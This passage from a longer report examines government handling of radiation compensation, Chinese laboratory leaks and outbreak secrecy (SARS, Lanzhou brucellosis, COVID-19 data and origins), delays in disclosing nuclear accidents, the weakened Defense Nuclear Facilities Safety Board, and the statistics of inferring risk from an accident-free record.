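In 1984 a federal judge ruled that the miners could not sue the government, though he wrote that their situation "cries for redress". Congress answered with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. It offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests, $75,000 to test participants and $100,000 to uranium miners. Miners had to prove high exposure with records that often did not exist, which the committee considered unfair.

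By 2025 the government had approved 27,310 claims from people living downwind, worth about $1.37 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Awards to Date* (2026). But the law had expired by then. The House had not passed a Senate-approved bill to extend and expand it, and the program stopped taking claims after June 10, 2024. Congress revived it on July 4, 2025, in a large budget law.

The new terms are more generous, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*:

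- People who lived downwind, test participants and uranium workers can each receive $100,000.
- The downwind area now includes all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico. New Mexico was the site of the first atomic test, in 1945, but the old law had left out the people who lived near it.
- Uranium workers qualify with one year of covered work and a listed disease.
- People who became ill after living near Manhattan Project waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska can receive at least $50,000, or their survivors $25,000.

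Claimants don't have to prove that radiation caused the illness. This spares families an argument that usually can't be settled scientifically, but it also means the government pays for some cancers that would have occurred anyway.

By February 2026 the Justice Department had approved only 1,900 claims under the new law. WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026) reported that nearly 50,000 were still waiting in October. The Justice Department (2026) announced that by November 17 it had approved more than 14,000 of over 67,000 claims and awarded more than $1 billion. The deadline for new claims is December 31, 2027.

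The law does not cover patients in medical experiments. It also leaves out Guam and many of the veterans who cleaned up test sites. ExchangeMonitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* describes an attempt to include them. A separate tribunal for the Marshall Islanders awarded about $1 billion in connection with Rongelap, based partly on Johnston and Barker's research in *Consequential Damages of Nuclear War*. The United States had set up the tribunal's fund with $150 million for all the islands' claims. The fund ran out, and most of the Rongelap award remains unpaid.

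## Chinese handling of laboratory incidents and outbreak data

The Chinese institutions in this section study diseases or make vaccines, and none is a weapons site. They belong in a study of custody because in each case the state held dangerous germs, controlled information about an outbreak, or both. The SARS outbreak of 2002, for example, did not start in a laboratory, and officials at first mishandled only the information about it. Two years later, a state institute let the same virus escape.

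### From the hospital to Geneva

In 2003, a Chinese doctor who saw a strange new disease was supposed to tell the local anti-epidemic station. The station told the provincial health bureau, and the bureau told the provincial government and the Ministry of Health in Beijing. The ministry could then inform the national leadership, the public and the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang followed SARS along this route in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), and found reasons for delay at nearly every step:

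- *Doctors* could face prosecution for speaking out, because an outbreak was a state secret until the ministry or a body it had authorized announced it.
- *Local and provincial officials* feared that bad news would cost them a promotion, and worried about its effect on economic growth. They also controlled the money and staff of the health bureaus that were supposed to report to Beijing.
- *The Ministry of Health* had little power over the provinces and none over military hospitals.
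- *National leaders* saw only what lower officials chose to send up.

When SARS emerged, international rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to tell WHO about it. Since 2007, a government has had 48 hours to assess a possible emergency and another 24 to notify WHO, but it faces no real penalty for being late. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* points out that animal diseases get stricter treatment, because a country that delays reporting them may lose its export markets.

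Huang acknowledges that officials anywhere would be tempted to protect the economy and keep people calm, but he thinks the temptation does more damage in China because citizens' groups cannot check what officials report. Some doctors accepted the official reasoning. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* quotes a Shanghai specialist who put social stability first: "if a few people's deaths are kept secret, it's worth it".

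### SARS and Jiang Yanyong

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province in mid-November 2002. Health workers noticed the disease within about a month, and by late January experts from the province and the health ministry had written a report. They marked it "top secret", and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The province then sent a bulletin to its hospitals, but most of the staff were away for the Chinese New Year.

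Rumors of a "deadly flu" spread by text message, and on February 11 Guangdong officials acknowledged 305 cases. Twelve days later, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the press from reporting on the disease. The secret marking had also kept the January report from other provinces and from Hong Kong. When a military hospital in Beijing admitted the city's first patient on March 2, its doctors knew very little about the disease. The city's leaders then hid the scale of the outbreak from both the Communist Party leadership and the public because the national legislature was about to meet.

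Secrecy was not the only cause of the epidemic. The January report did not mention that the disease was highly contagious, apparently because its writers did not know. Canada also struggled to control SARS.

On April 3 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said Beijing had seen only 12 cases of SARS. Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired surgeon at the same military hospital, knew that dozens of SARS patients were in hospital. The next day he sent a signed statement to the state broadcaster and a Hong Kong television station, and neither replied. *My Meeting With Jiang Yanyong* describes how Jakes, a Beijing correspondent for Time, got a copy on April 8. Time published the story within a day. On April 20 the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and removed the minister and the city's mayor. The city eventually recorded 2,521 probable cases and 193 deaths.

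Zhang may not have known the true number, because the military hospitals withheld their figures from his ministry until mid-April. But he was a former military doctor, and Jiang had learned the facts by talking to colleagues. Whether or not the minister lied, someone in the reporting chain was concealing cases, which makes this a cover-up rather than ordinary secrecy.

After the leadership began to take SARS seriously, China brought it under control by late June. Jiang's disclosure probably saved many lives, but the authorities later put him under house arrest for speaking out on politics. When he died in 2023, censors suppressed the news and even his name, according to LAist (2023).

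### The 2004 escapes in Beijing

After the SARS epidemic, many laboratories kept samples of the virus. One worker in Singapore and another in Taiwan caught it in laboratory accidents in late 2003, but neither infected anyone else. The accidents at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing were more serious.

The institute studied live SARS virus in a high-security laboratory. Staff there treated some of the virus with detergent to kill it and took it to an ordinary laboratory, where other people worked on diarrhea viruses. Nobody had tested whether the treatment worked, and nobody checked each batch. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, who included officials of Beijing's health bureau, reconstructed what followed:

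- *Early February 2004.* Two workers in the diarrhea laboratory develop an illness like SARS. They recover and infect nobody else.
- *March 25.* A graduate student who works on a different virus gets a fever. She infects a nurse in Beijing and, after a train journey home to Anhui province, her mother falls ill too.
- *April 5.* The nurse becomes ill. Her doctors suspect tuberculosis, and she infects three relatives and two patients in her ward.
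- *April 17.* A second researcher at the institute falls ill, with no known link to the student.
- *April 21–22.* The nurse tests positive, and the health ministry informs WHO.

In all, 11 people caught SARS, and the student's mother died. Health workers quarantined 862 contacts, and the outbreak ended within weeks. Virus fragments from the mother closely matched a strain used in the ordinary laboratory, which is good evidence that the virus came from there. The exact route is less certain, and WHO said in July that it could not fully exclude other explanations.

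In a statement reprinted by Infection Control Today as *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004), WHO praised how quickly China had traced and isolated contacts but said it had not received all the details. The first official count also left out the two workers who had fallen ill in February. If the institute had investigated their illnesses at the time, it could have found the fault before the student got sick. It is unclear whether managers hid the cases or failed to recognize them.

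The punishments were unusually public. On July 1 the director of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), which ran the institute, resigned along with a deputy, and the ministry removed three other officials. *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (Zhang, 2004), published in the state-run China Daily, reported that the center had let researchers use infected material in ordinary laboratories and had failed to report their illnesses promptly. Staff at the institute, like those at Dugway, had wrongly believed that their germs were dead, but SARS, unlike Dugway's anthrax, spreads between people.

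### The Lanzhou vaccine plant

In 2019, a factory in the northwestern city of Lanzhou was making animal vaccines against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that causes recurring fever and joint pain and can last for years. It rarely kills and seldom passes between people. Between July 24 and August 20, the factory used expired disinfectant, which left live bacteria in its waste gas. The wind carried the bacteria to a veterinary research institute and the surrounding neighborhoods.

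Two students at the institute tested positive on November 28. The city announced the leak on December 26, about four months after it ended, and said that 203 people had antibodies, a sign of infection. It assured residents that the bacteria would not harm their health. By the end of February 2020, more than 3,000 people had tested positive. The city did not publish the new total until September, a day after the Chinese news magazine Caixin exposed the scale of the outbreak, according to Caixin's *Northwest China's Lanzhou Finally Recognizes Extent of Last Year's Brucellosis Outbreak* (2020).

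| Date of count | People tested | People positive |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | About 4,000 | 203 |
| September 14, 2020 | Nearly 22,000 | 3,245 |
| Early November 2020 | 55,725 | 6,620 |
| November 30, 2020 | 68,571 | 10,528 |

Wider testing explains the rising numbers better than the claim in *Epidemiological indicators* that transmission continued for at least 12 months. The city kept extending testing to more groups, such as temporary residents and people who had moved away. Many of those who tested positive may not have felt ill. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* reports that only one of the 181 people who tested positive at the veterinary institute had symptoms at the time. But the authorities never published proper clinical data on the residents, so outsiders cannot tell how many became chronically sick.

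Because of the delay, thousands of people missed the period when treatment works best. Residents told Caixin that doctors had seemed reluctant to diagnose brucellosis, whereas doctors in Sverdlovsk had at least treated their patients for anthrax.

The factory's owner is a state-controlled company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. Its first compensation offer gave most victims no more than 7,571 yuan (about $1,115), barred them from claiming more later and required them to keep the terms secret, according to Caixin's *Most Infection Victims in Factory Negligence Case to Get $1,115 or Less* (2020). By early November, only 337 people had accepted. The company then promised to pay for future harm and raised its fund from 30 million to 80 million yuan. By the end of November, 3,244 people had signed, for an average of about 7,450 yuan each, according to Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak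 Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020). Eight people at the factory lost their jobs or received warnings.

In December 2020 another vaccine maker, in Chongqing, found that 61 of its 140 employees were infected. This time the company stopped production immediately, and the bacteria did not reach the neighborhood.

### COVID-19: what China shared

WHO counts more than 7 million reported deaths from COVID-19 and estimates that the real toll is at least 20 million. China's part in the pandemic raises two disputed questions: whether officials shared what they knew, and where the virus came from. The first has a much clearer answer.

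After SARS, China built an online system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to Beijing, bypassing local officials. When the first known patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals there still deferred to local officials, who kept cases out of the system, as the New York Times reported in March 2020. On December 30, the eye doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates about a disease like SARS. Four days later, the police reprimanded him for spreading rumors. He died of COVID-19 in February, and a national inquiry later found the reprimand improper.

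Wuhan published a notice about the outbreak on December 31, 2019, and WHO learned of the outbreak from that notice. On January 14, 2020, China's health minister told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press. The government did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until January 20.

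Scientists outside China needed the virus's full genetic sequence to make tests and vaccines. Several Chinese laboratories had it by about January 5, but on January 3 the health authorities had forbidden them to publish without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let an Australian colleague post his team's sequence on January 11. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day, and official laboratories released their own sequences. Records published by a US congressional committee in 2024 show that another Chinese researcher had sent a nearly identical sequence to an American database on December 28. The database's staff asked for missing technical details, received no reply and never published the sequence.

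In fairness, the world had this genome within two weeks of the first public notice, while in 2003 laboratories outside mainland China released the SARS genome about five months after the first known case. But infections could double in less than a week, so two weeks mattered a great deal.

Some data also disappeared after scientists had shared it. In June 2020 the US National Institutes of Health removed a set of early Wuhan sequences from its archive at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. The American biologist Jesse Bloom recovered part of the set from backup copies in 2021. In early 2023 China CDC posted genetic data from swabs taken in January 2020 at Wuhan's Huanan market, which had sold live wild animals. Foreign scientists downloaded the files before they became inaccessible. According to CIDRAP's *WHO details discussions over newly revealed Wuhan market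 SARS-CoV-2 sequences*, some samples contained both the virus and DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. Researchers may withdraw data for an innocent reason, such as an unfinished paper, but in both cases outsiders lost access to evidence that no one could collect again.

A joint team from WHO and China visited Wuhan in early 2021 and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", although its foreign members had not received the raw data on the earliest patients. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not believe the assessment of a laboratory leak "was extensive enough" (Scientific American, *WHO Report on COVID Pandemic Origins Zeroes In on Animal Markets*). In July 2021 China rejected a second phase that would have included audits of Wuhan's laboratories. WHO (2025) said it had requested but still not received hundreds of early virus sequences, more detail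 on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

### COVID-19: where the virus came from

The case for a natural origin starts with the Huanan market. Many of the earliest known patients had worked or shopped there, and others with no known link to it lived nearby. Positive swabs were concentrated in the part of the market where traders sold wildlife. SARS had also reached people through traded animals. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the closest known relatives of the virus, found in bats in China and Laos, are too distant to be its direct source. An infected person could also have brought the virus to the market, and doctors looking for cases linked to it may have missed earlier ones elsewhere.

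The case for an accident rests largely on location and opportunity. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had one of the world's largest programs on SARS-like bat viruses and did some of this work at a fairly low safety level. In 2018 it was a partner in an American grant proposal to give such viruses a furin cleavage site, a feature that can help a virus enter human cells. The US defense research agency DARPA rejected the proposal. Unlike its known close relatives, the virus that causes COVID-19 has this feature. But more distant coronaviruses have evolved it naturally, and no public evidence shows that the institute held the virus or anything close enough to become it. The institute says its staff tested negative for antibodies, but no outsider has been able to check this claim.

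A WHO advisory group of 27 scientists reviewed all this in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). It judged a natural origin the best supported hypothesis and found no scientific evidence favoring deliberate manipulation. It concluded that a laboratory accident could not be proved or ruled out without the missing records. Four members, including the Chinese and Russian ones, asked not to be listed as authors. Critics quoted in Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) complained that the report added almost nothing new. Twenty-three of the group's original members repeated its conclusions in February 2026 in *COVID's origins* (2026), a comment in Nature.

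Intelligence agencies are divided. Their positions as of early 2025 were:

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four other US agencies | Natural | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA, which had been undecided until January 2025 | Laboratory | Low |
| Germany's BND, in a 2020 assessment that the press revealed in 2025 | Laboratory | 80 to 95 percent likely |

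"Low confidence" means an agency considers its information scant or unreliable, so three US agencies leaning toward a laboratory origin are not three independent pieces of evidence. US intelligence agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon.

In a white paper in April 2025, the Chinese government said it had shared information promptly and repeated the joint team's verdict that a laboratory leak was "extremely unlikely". It also suggested that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States, and it wanted the search for the origin to continue there. Reports of infections outside China before December 2019 remain unconfirmed because nobody has backed them with a virus sequence or a sufficiently specific antibody test.

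The American government has become just as certain of the opposite view. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory accident as established, arguing in part that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. But scientists needed about 15 years to find bat viruses containing all the genetic parts of the first SARS virus. The page also cites illnesses among researchers at the Wuhan institute in the fall of 2019, although US intelligence agencies had said in 2023 that those symptoms could have had many causes.

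The US government has also withheld evidence. In June 2025 Tedros said that WHO had asked other governments for their intelligence reports and had not received them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. The dispute was still going on in November 2026. A retired CIA officer argued that the reports remain readable after redaction, according to *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026), an article from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The US intelligence director's office maintains that it cannot release more.

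### Why the missing data matters

China's secrecy is weak evidence that it is hiding a laboratory accident, though many people see it as a sign of one. As the earlier cases show, officials also concealed SARS in 2003, when no laboratory was to blame. As a hypothetical example, if officials withheld records after 90 percent of natural outbreaks and 95 percent of laboratory accidents, learning that they had done so would raise the odds of an accident by only about 6 percent.

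*Epidemiological indicators* has a similar limitation. It lists features that known laboratory outbreaks shared, such as delayed announcements, and finds several of them in COVID-19, but stresses that this does not establish the origin. It also does not test the list on natural outbreaks, which often have delayed announcements too.

The available evidence favors a natural origin, but much more of it comes from the market than from the institute. Scientists swabbed the market and published many papers about it, while nobody independent has examined the institute's notebooks, freezers or staff health records. The lack of evidence for a laboratory accident is therefore only weak evidence against one. The market evidence is also incomplete, because traders had removed the live wildlife before samplers could test it. The laboratory records may still exist and could show whether the institute had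 a close relative of the virus. If China released them and they contained no sign of an accident, the case for one would become much weaker, though people who distrust the government might suspect the records had been edited.

### What improved

China's reporting improved after the SARS epidemic. The Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges* reports that officials gave regular briefings and openly announced suspected and confirmed SARS cases in early 2004, but that the authorities also detained and questioned journalists from the newspaper that had first reported the new cases. In 2013, when a new bird flu called H7N9 infected people in eastern China, the government notified WHO and shared the virus's genome on the day it announced the first three cases.

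After the 2004 escapes, the government issued its first national safety regulation for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A broader biosecurity law took effect in April 2021. It sorts laboratories by risk and forbids anyone to conceal, falsify or delay a required report of an infectious disease, or to stop someone else from making one. It also allows only government bodies to announce major biosecurity incidents. A revised infectious disease law, in force since September 2025, protects people who report a suspected outbreak that turns out to be a false alarm.

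These rules would have helped Li Wenliang only if he had reported through official channels. He warned his classmates privately, and Jiang Yanyong went to the press after officials had published a false count. Chinese law still gives little protection to a doctor who does either.

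## How concealed failures come to light, and what oversight follows

Jiang Yanyong's statement about Beijing's hidden SARS patients reached the public within five days because a foreign reporter got a copy. Concealed failures usually take far longer to come out, and the table shows how long it took for nine of them.

| Failure | Year | First reliable public account | Disclosure lag | How it came out |
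|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Run at Hanford | 1949 | 1986 | 37 years | Activists and reporters read released files |
| Kyshtym explosion | 1957 | 1976 | 19 years | An exiled Soviet scientist |
| Windscale fire: full inquiry report | 1957 | 1988 | 30 years | Routine opening of old government files |
| Goldsboro: how close the bomb came | 1961 | 2013 | 52 years | A journalist's freedom of information request |
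| Nerve gas leak at Dugway | 1968 | 1968 | Days | A US senator |
| Soviet biological weapons program | 1971 | 1992 | 21 years | Defectors, then a change of regime |
| Khan's theft of centrifuge secrets | 1975 | 1979 | About 4 years | Journalists |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak | 1979 | 1992 | 13 years | A change of regime, then foreign scientists |
| Hidden SARS cases in Beijing | 2003 | 2003 | About five weeks | A doctor and a foreign reporter |

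The median lag is 19 years, and the true median is probably longer, because failures that are still secret can't appear in the table. Some of the dates are debatable. The plutonium injections, for example, could be counted as disclosed in 1971, when the public could first see the main report, or in 1993, when Eileen Welsome's articles were published.

The two quickest disclosures involved harm that outsiders could see. Ranchers found dead sheep near Dugway, and doctors in several Beijing hospitals were treating SARS patients. At Goldsboro, anyone nearby could see the wreckage, but only a few engineers knew what had happened to the switches, and their reports were classified.

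Defectors mostly inform foreign governments, which may keep the information to themselves. The British and American governments had still not published Vladimir Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat when Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Lawsuits can force disclosure, as one did with the Bush–Putin conversations about Khan, but fear of lawsuits was one reason the Atomic Energy Commission hid the injections. Only some countries have freedom of information laws, but these laws can also expose other governments' failures. Files released under the American law helped confirm one of the worst Soviet nuclear accidents.

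### Kyshtym and Windscale

On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the southern Urals. Its cooling system had failed, the water had boiled away, and the salts left behind overheated and blew up with the force of perhaps 70 tons of TNT or more. The explosion was chemical, but the salts were intensely radioactive. Most of the material fell near the tank, and the rest drifted northeast over a strip about 300 kilometers long.

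Soviet authorities moved about a thousand people out of the nearest villages within about ten days, and roughly 10,000 in all over the next two years, mostly without telling them why. A regional newspaper attributed the strange glow in the sky to the northern lights. The plant's city was missing from maps, so the disaster later took the name of a nearby town, Kyshtym.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the explosion in the magazine New Scientist in November 1976. He had assumed that Western experts already knew about it. Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "rubbish". Another émigré scientist, Lev Tumerman, then described driving through the area in 1960, past abandoned villages and signs telling drivers to keep their windows shut and not to stop.

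In 1977 an anti-nuclear group founded by the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader obtained CIA files through a freedom of information request. The agency had been collecting reports of an accident in the Urals since the late 1950s. Medvedev found further evidence in Soviet ecology journals, where scientists had published studies of fish and plants in radioactive lakes without saying where the lakes were. The species and the mix of radioactive elements indicated that the lakes were in the Urals and had been contaminated around 1957. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989.

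Eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, workers at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, discovered a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. Operators had been heating its graphite core to release energy that builds up in graphite under radiation. They heated it a second time, and some of the fuel caught fire. Workers put the fire out with water on October 11. Filters on the chimney caught part of the radioactivity, but enough iodine escaped for the government to ban milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Later estimates of the resulting cancers range from roughly 100 to 240.

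Britain announced the 1957 Windscale fire promptly, so this was a much milder case of concealment than Kyshtym. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, held back the full report of the inquiry led by the physicist William Penney. The summary that the government published in November admitted to poor instruments and weak organization, and blamed the operators' judgment, which many of them resented for decades. Macmillan was trying to persuade the US Congress to share nuclear weapons secrets with Britain again, and he wrote in his diary that publishing the report might spoil the chance. The two countries signed their agreement in July 1958, and the full report came out in January 1988. This is hard to defend as ordinary secrecy, because Macmillan was protecting a negotiation more than any technical secret.

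The CIA's silence about Kyshtym is harder to explain, since publicizing an accident on that scale would have embarrassed Moscow. Nader's group suspected that the agency wanted to protect the American nuclear industry. No declassified document proves this, and there are more routine explanations, such as that the early reports contradicted each other and that publishing them could have exposed the CIA's sources. Still, the United States also stored liquid waste from plutonium production in tanks, at Hanford, and publicity about the Soviet tank would have led to questions about the American ones.

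Washington pressed Moscow for an explanation of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak within a year. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, so Moscow could not easily turn the accusation back on it. A government may well expose a rival's failure when it could not have had the same failure itself, but governments that run similar plants share an interest in keeping quiet. Their silence prevents engineers from learning from accidents elsewhere.

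### A safety board that can only recommend

Disclosure after 30 years doesn't protect people who work at a plant today, so the United States eventually tried permanent oversight. For most of the Cold War, the Energy Department and its predecessors ran the weapons plants with little outside supervision. By the 1980s the press was reporting contaminated soil and water and worker safety violations, according to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster increased concern, partly because one of Hanford's reactors had a graphite core like Chernobyl's.

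In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The president nominates experts for its five seats, and the Senate confirms them. One of the board's early concerns was whether some of Hanford's waste tanks could explode. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) describes how the board works from the Energy Department's side. The board has resident inspectors at five sites, takes safety complaints from workers and the public, and typically receives more than 3,000 documents a year.

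The board may review the design, operation and dismantling of the department's defense nuclear facilities, including waste stores. Its remit excludes naval reactors, the transport of nuclear materials and the safety of the weapons themselves, but it can oversee the buildings where workers assemble weapons and take them apart.

By law, the energy secretary both operates and regulates these sites, and the board only advises. It can investigate, hold hearings, demand reports and issue formal recommendations, which the secretary must answer but may reject. Enforcement powers would have let the board's five outside experts stop nuclear weapons production on safety grounds, a decision Congress left to the secretary.

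The board therefore depends on seeing what goes on and on getting Congress and the public to care. When the department rejected a 2019 recommendation about the danger to workers near a tritium plant in South Carolina, the board required an annual progress report. The one due in April 2026 had not arrived by July.

### Vacant seats and refused requests

Four of the board's five seats are now empty, and one member is not enough for a quorum. The chair retired in January 2025, and Thomas Summers left in October 2025 at the end of his second term, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The society dates the loss of the quorum to January 31, 2025, but the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025), a coalition of advocacy groups, wrote in September 2025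 that the two members then remaining still had a temporary quorum.

Without a quorum, the board can't issue formal recommendations. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to the board's staff, including the power to demand reports from the department (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). The staff still inspect and publish. Congress still funds the board, and the House's defense bill for 2027 would authorize up to $45 million for it (ExchangeMonitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*).

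DNFSB's access got worse quickly. DNFSB (2025) told Congress there were no refusals in the first half of 2025. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) complained of delays but reported no formal refusal. By July, DNFSB (2026) had counted eight explicit refusals in six months and called its difficulties "the most significant in its history".

NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, shut the board's staff out of a regular safety call with its sites and refused them schedules of hazardous experiments in Nevada. It also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The board could not complete a review of electrical testers at Pantex, where engineers worry about stray current for the same reason that Sandia's designers did.

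The department gave its reasons in a memo of March 10, which DNFSB (2026) published in April with a rebuttal. James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson, from the department's cleanup office, told field managers that the board's staff had at times asked for more than the law allows. They argued that:

- the board advises and has no power to direct operations;
- its authority covers only standards currently in force, so it should not see drafts;
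- the president and the secretary are entitled to keep internal deliberations private;
- many buildings at these sites are not defense nuclear facilities, and weapon safety is outside the board's functions.

Managers who doubted that a request was proper were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. Some officials also argued that the department did not have to respond to certain requests while the board lacked a quorum.

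The department is right that the board can't give orders and has a limited remit, but its case on drafts and weapons information is much weaker. The law lets the secretary refuse access to a person who lacks a clearance or doesn't need the information for their work, but it leaves the board to judge what its own duties require. The memo cites the exclusion of weapon safety but omits the next sentence of the law, which entitles the board to any weapons information it needs.

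The department had already introduced similar limits in 2018, while denying that it was changing its approach to safety, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. Congress then amended the law to make clear that the board may see deliberative documents but not publish them.

### Project Velocity and the staff cuts

The refusals came while the department was rewriting its own rules. Under Project Velocity, officials are reviewing roughly 80 internal orders on safety, construction and oversight. The directors of the weapons laboratories told a conference in January 2026 that many old rules were responses to particular incidents and had become hard to remove even when they duplicated others (Wilden, *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key To*). Thom Mason, who runs Los Alamos, welcomed the changes but warned that they would last only if the laboratories kept workers,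 the public and nuclear materials safe.

NNSA's main argument is urgency. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026), the agency's head told Congress that the United States faces two near-peer nuclear rivals for the first time, and that some of its factories date from the Manhattan Project. He wants Los Alamos to be able to produce at least 100 plutonium cores by the end of 2028. New buildings would be safer and allow faster production, so speed and safety don't always conflict.

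Critics see the project as a way to weaken protection, and the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) describes that as the project's apparent purpose. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the department has stopped using its established system for collecting comments on draft rules and the board has not received the drafts. One document that the board's staff requested but did not get is about eliminating the principle that radiation doses should be "As Low As Reasonably Achievable".

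In June 2026, a fire broke out at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. Horwath (2026) reported in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that it was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, and that most of the plutonium building's glove boxes lack the required automatic fire suppression.

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where the government buries plutonium-contaminated waste deep under New Mexico, had two near misses in August, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026). Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) use "near miss" in the ordinary workplace sense, without implying a possible catastrophe. That same month, an emergency-escape hoist fell about 1,600 feet to the bottom of the mine. The cause was a 20-year-old cable, according to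 Rio Grande Sun's *Feds Offer Explanation for Fallen WIPP Lift* (2026).

DNFSB's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) Report for September 2025* (2025) records that the board had written to the department in June 2025 about the reliability of the site's evacuation hoists. According to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP management tells DNFSB old hoist not a safety concern* (2026), the department replied in December that all the hoists had reliability problems because of their age, but that these "do not present safety risks to employees". The board had identified the right problem more than a year before the fall but had no power to order a new cable.

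NNSA also has fewer federal staff to supervise its contractors. In October GAO reported that the agency's federal workforce had fallen by 236 from a peak of 1,991, or about 12 percent, by early 2026. Those who left included nuclear engineers, and most had chosen to retire or resign. The agency hired very few replacements after presidential directives limited hiring. Oversight of nuclear material security shrank too, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026).

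State governments can take enforcement action as well as advise. On December 4, 2026, New Mexico moved to revoke the waste site's permit because federal officials had not dealt with some 2,600 deteriorating drums of radioactive waste at Los Alamos, according to Scripps News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab pose* (2026). The department can't ignore this as easily as a letter from the board. But carrying out the threat could leave the drums with nowhere to go, because the site is the country's only underground repository for such waste.

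## What a record without a catastrophe can and cannot prove

Safety inspectors mostly deal with failures that hurt a few people or nobody, such as the hoist that fell down the New Mexico mine. As far as outsiders know, no country has had the failure people fear most, an accidental nuclear explosion. The United States has not had even a partial one, according to Reese. In the 1970s, senior officials found this record reassuring when Sandia's engineers asked for safer weapons. Statistics can show how much reassurance the record justified.

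### The rule of three

Suppose each accident with a nuclear weapon has the same unknown chance, p, of causing a nuclear explosion, and that the accidents are independent of each other. The chance of getting through n accidents without an explosion is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians often set the limit at 5 percent and look for the value of p that would give a clean record exactly that chance:

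1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3.
4. Therefore p ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the rule of three puts a rough upper limit of 3/n on its chance per trial, with 95 percent confidence. None of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list caused a nuclear explosion, which gives a limit of about 9 percent per accident. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion give a limit of about 3.7 percent per year.

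The true risk may be far lower than these limits, but we can't show this from the record. One version of the American design target was one in a million per year for the whole stockpile, and the 3.7 percent limit is about 37,000 times higher. Bringing the limit down to that target would take three million years without an explosion.

A clean record also does little to distinguish a safe arsenal from a fairly dangerous one. An arsenal with a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe would still have a 45 percent chance of going 80 years without one, compared with almost 100 percent for an arsenal that met its target. Such a record is therefore only about twice as likely with the safer arsenal, even though the other is ten thousand times more dangerous.

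The calculation also assumes the risk is the same every year. A bomber on airborne alert in 1961 and a modern missile in its silo carry very different risks, so decades without a catastrophe involving one are weak evidence about the safety of the other.

### Multiplying the steps of a near-miss

A near-miss is more informative than a year without incidents, because investigators can see how far events went and what stopped them. They can divide a catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply those chances to estimate the overall risk.

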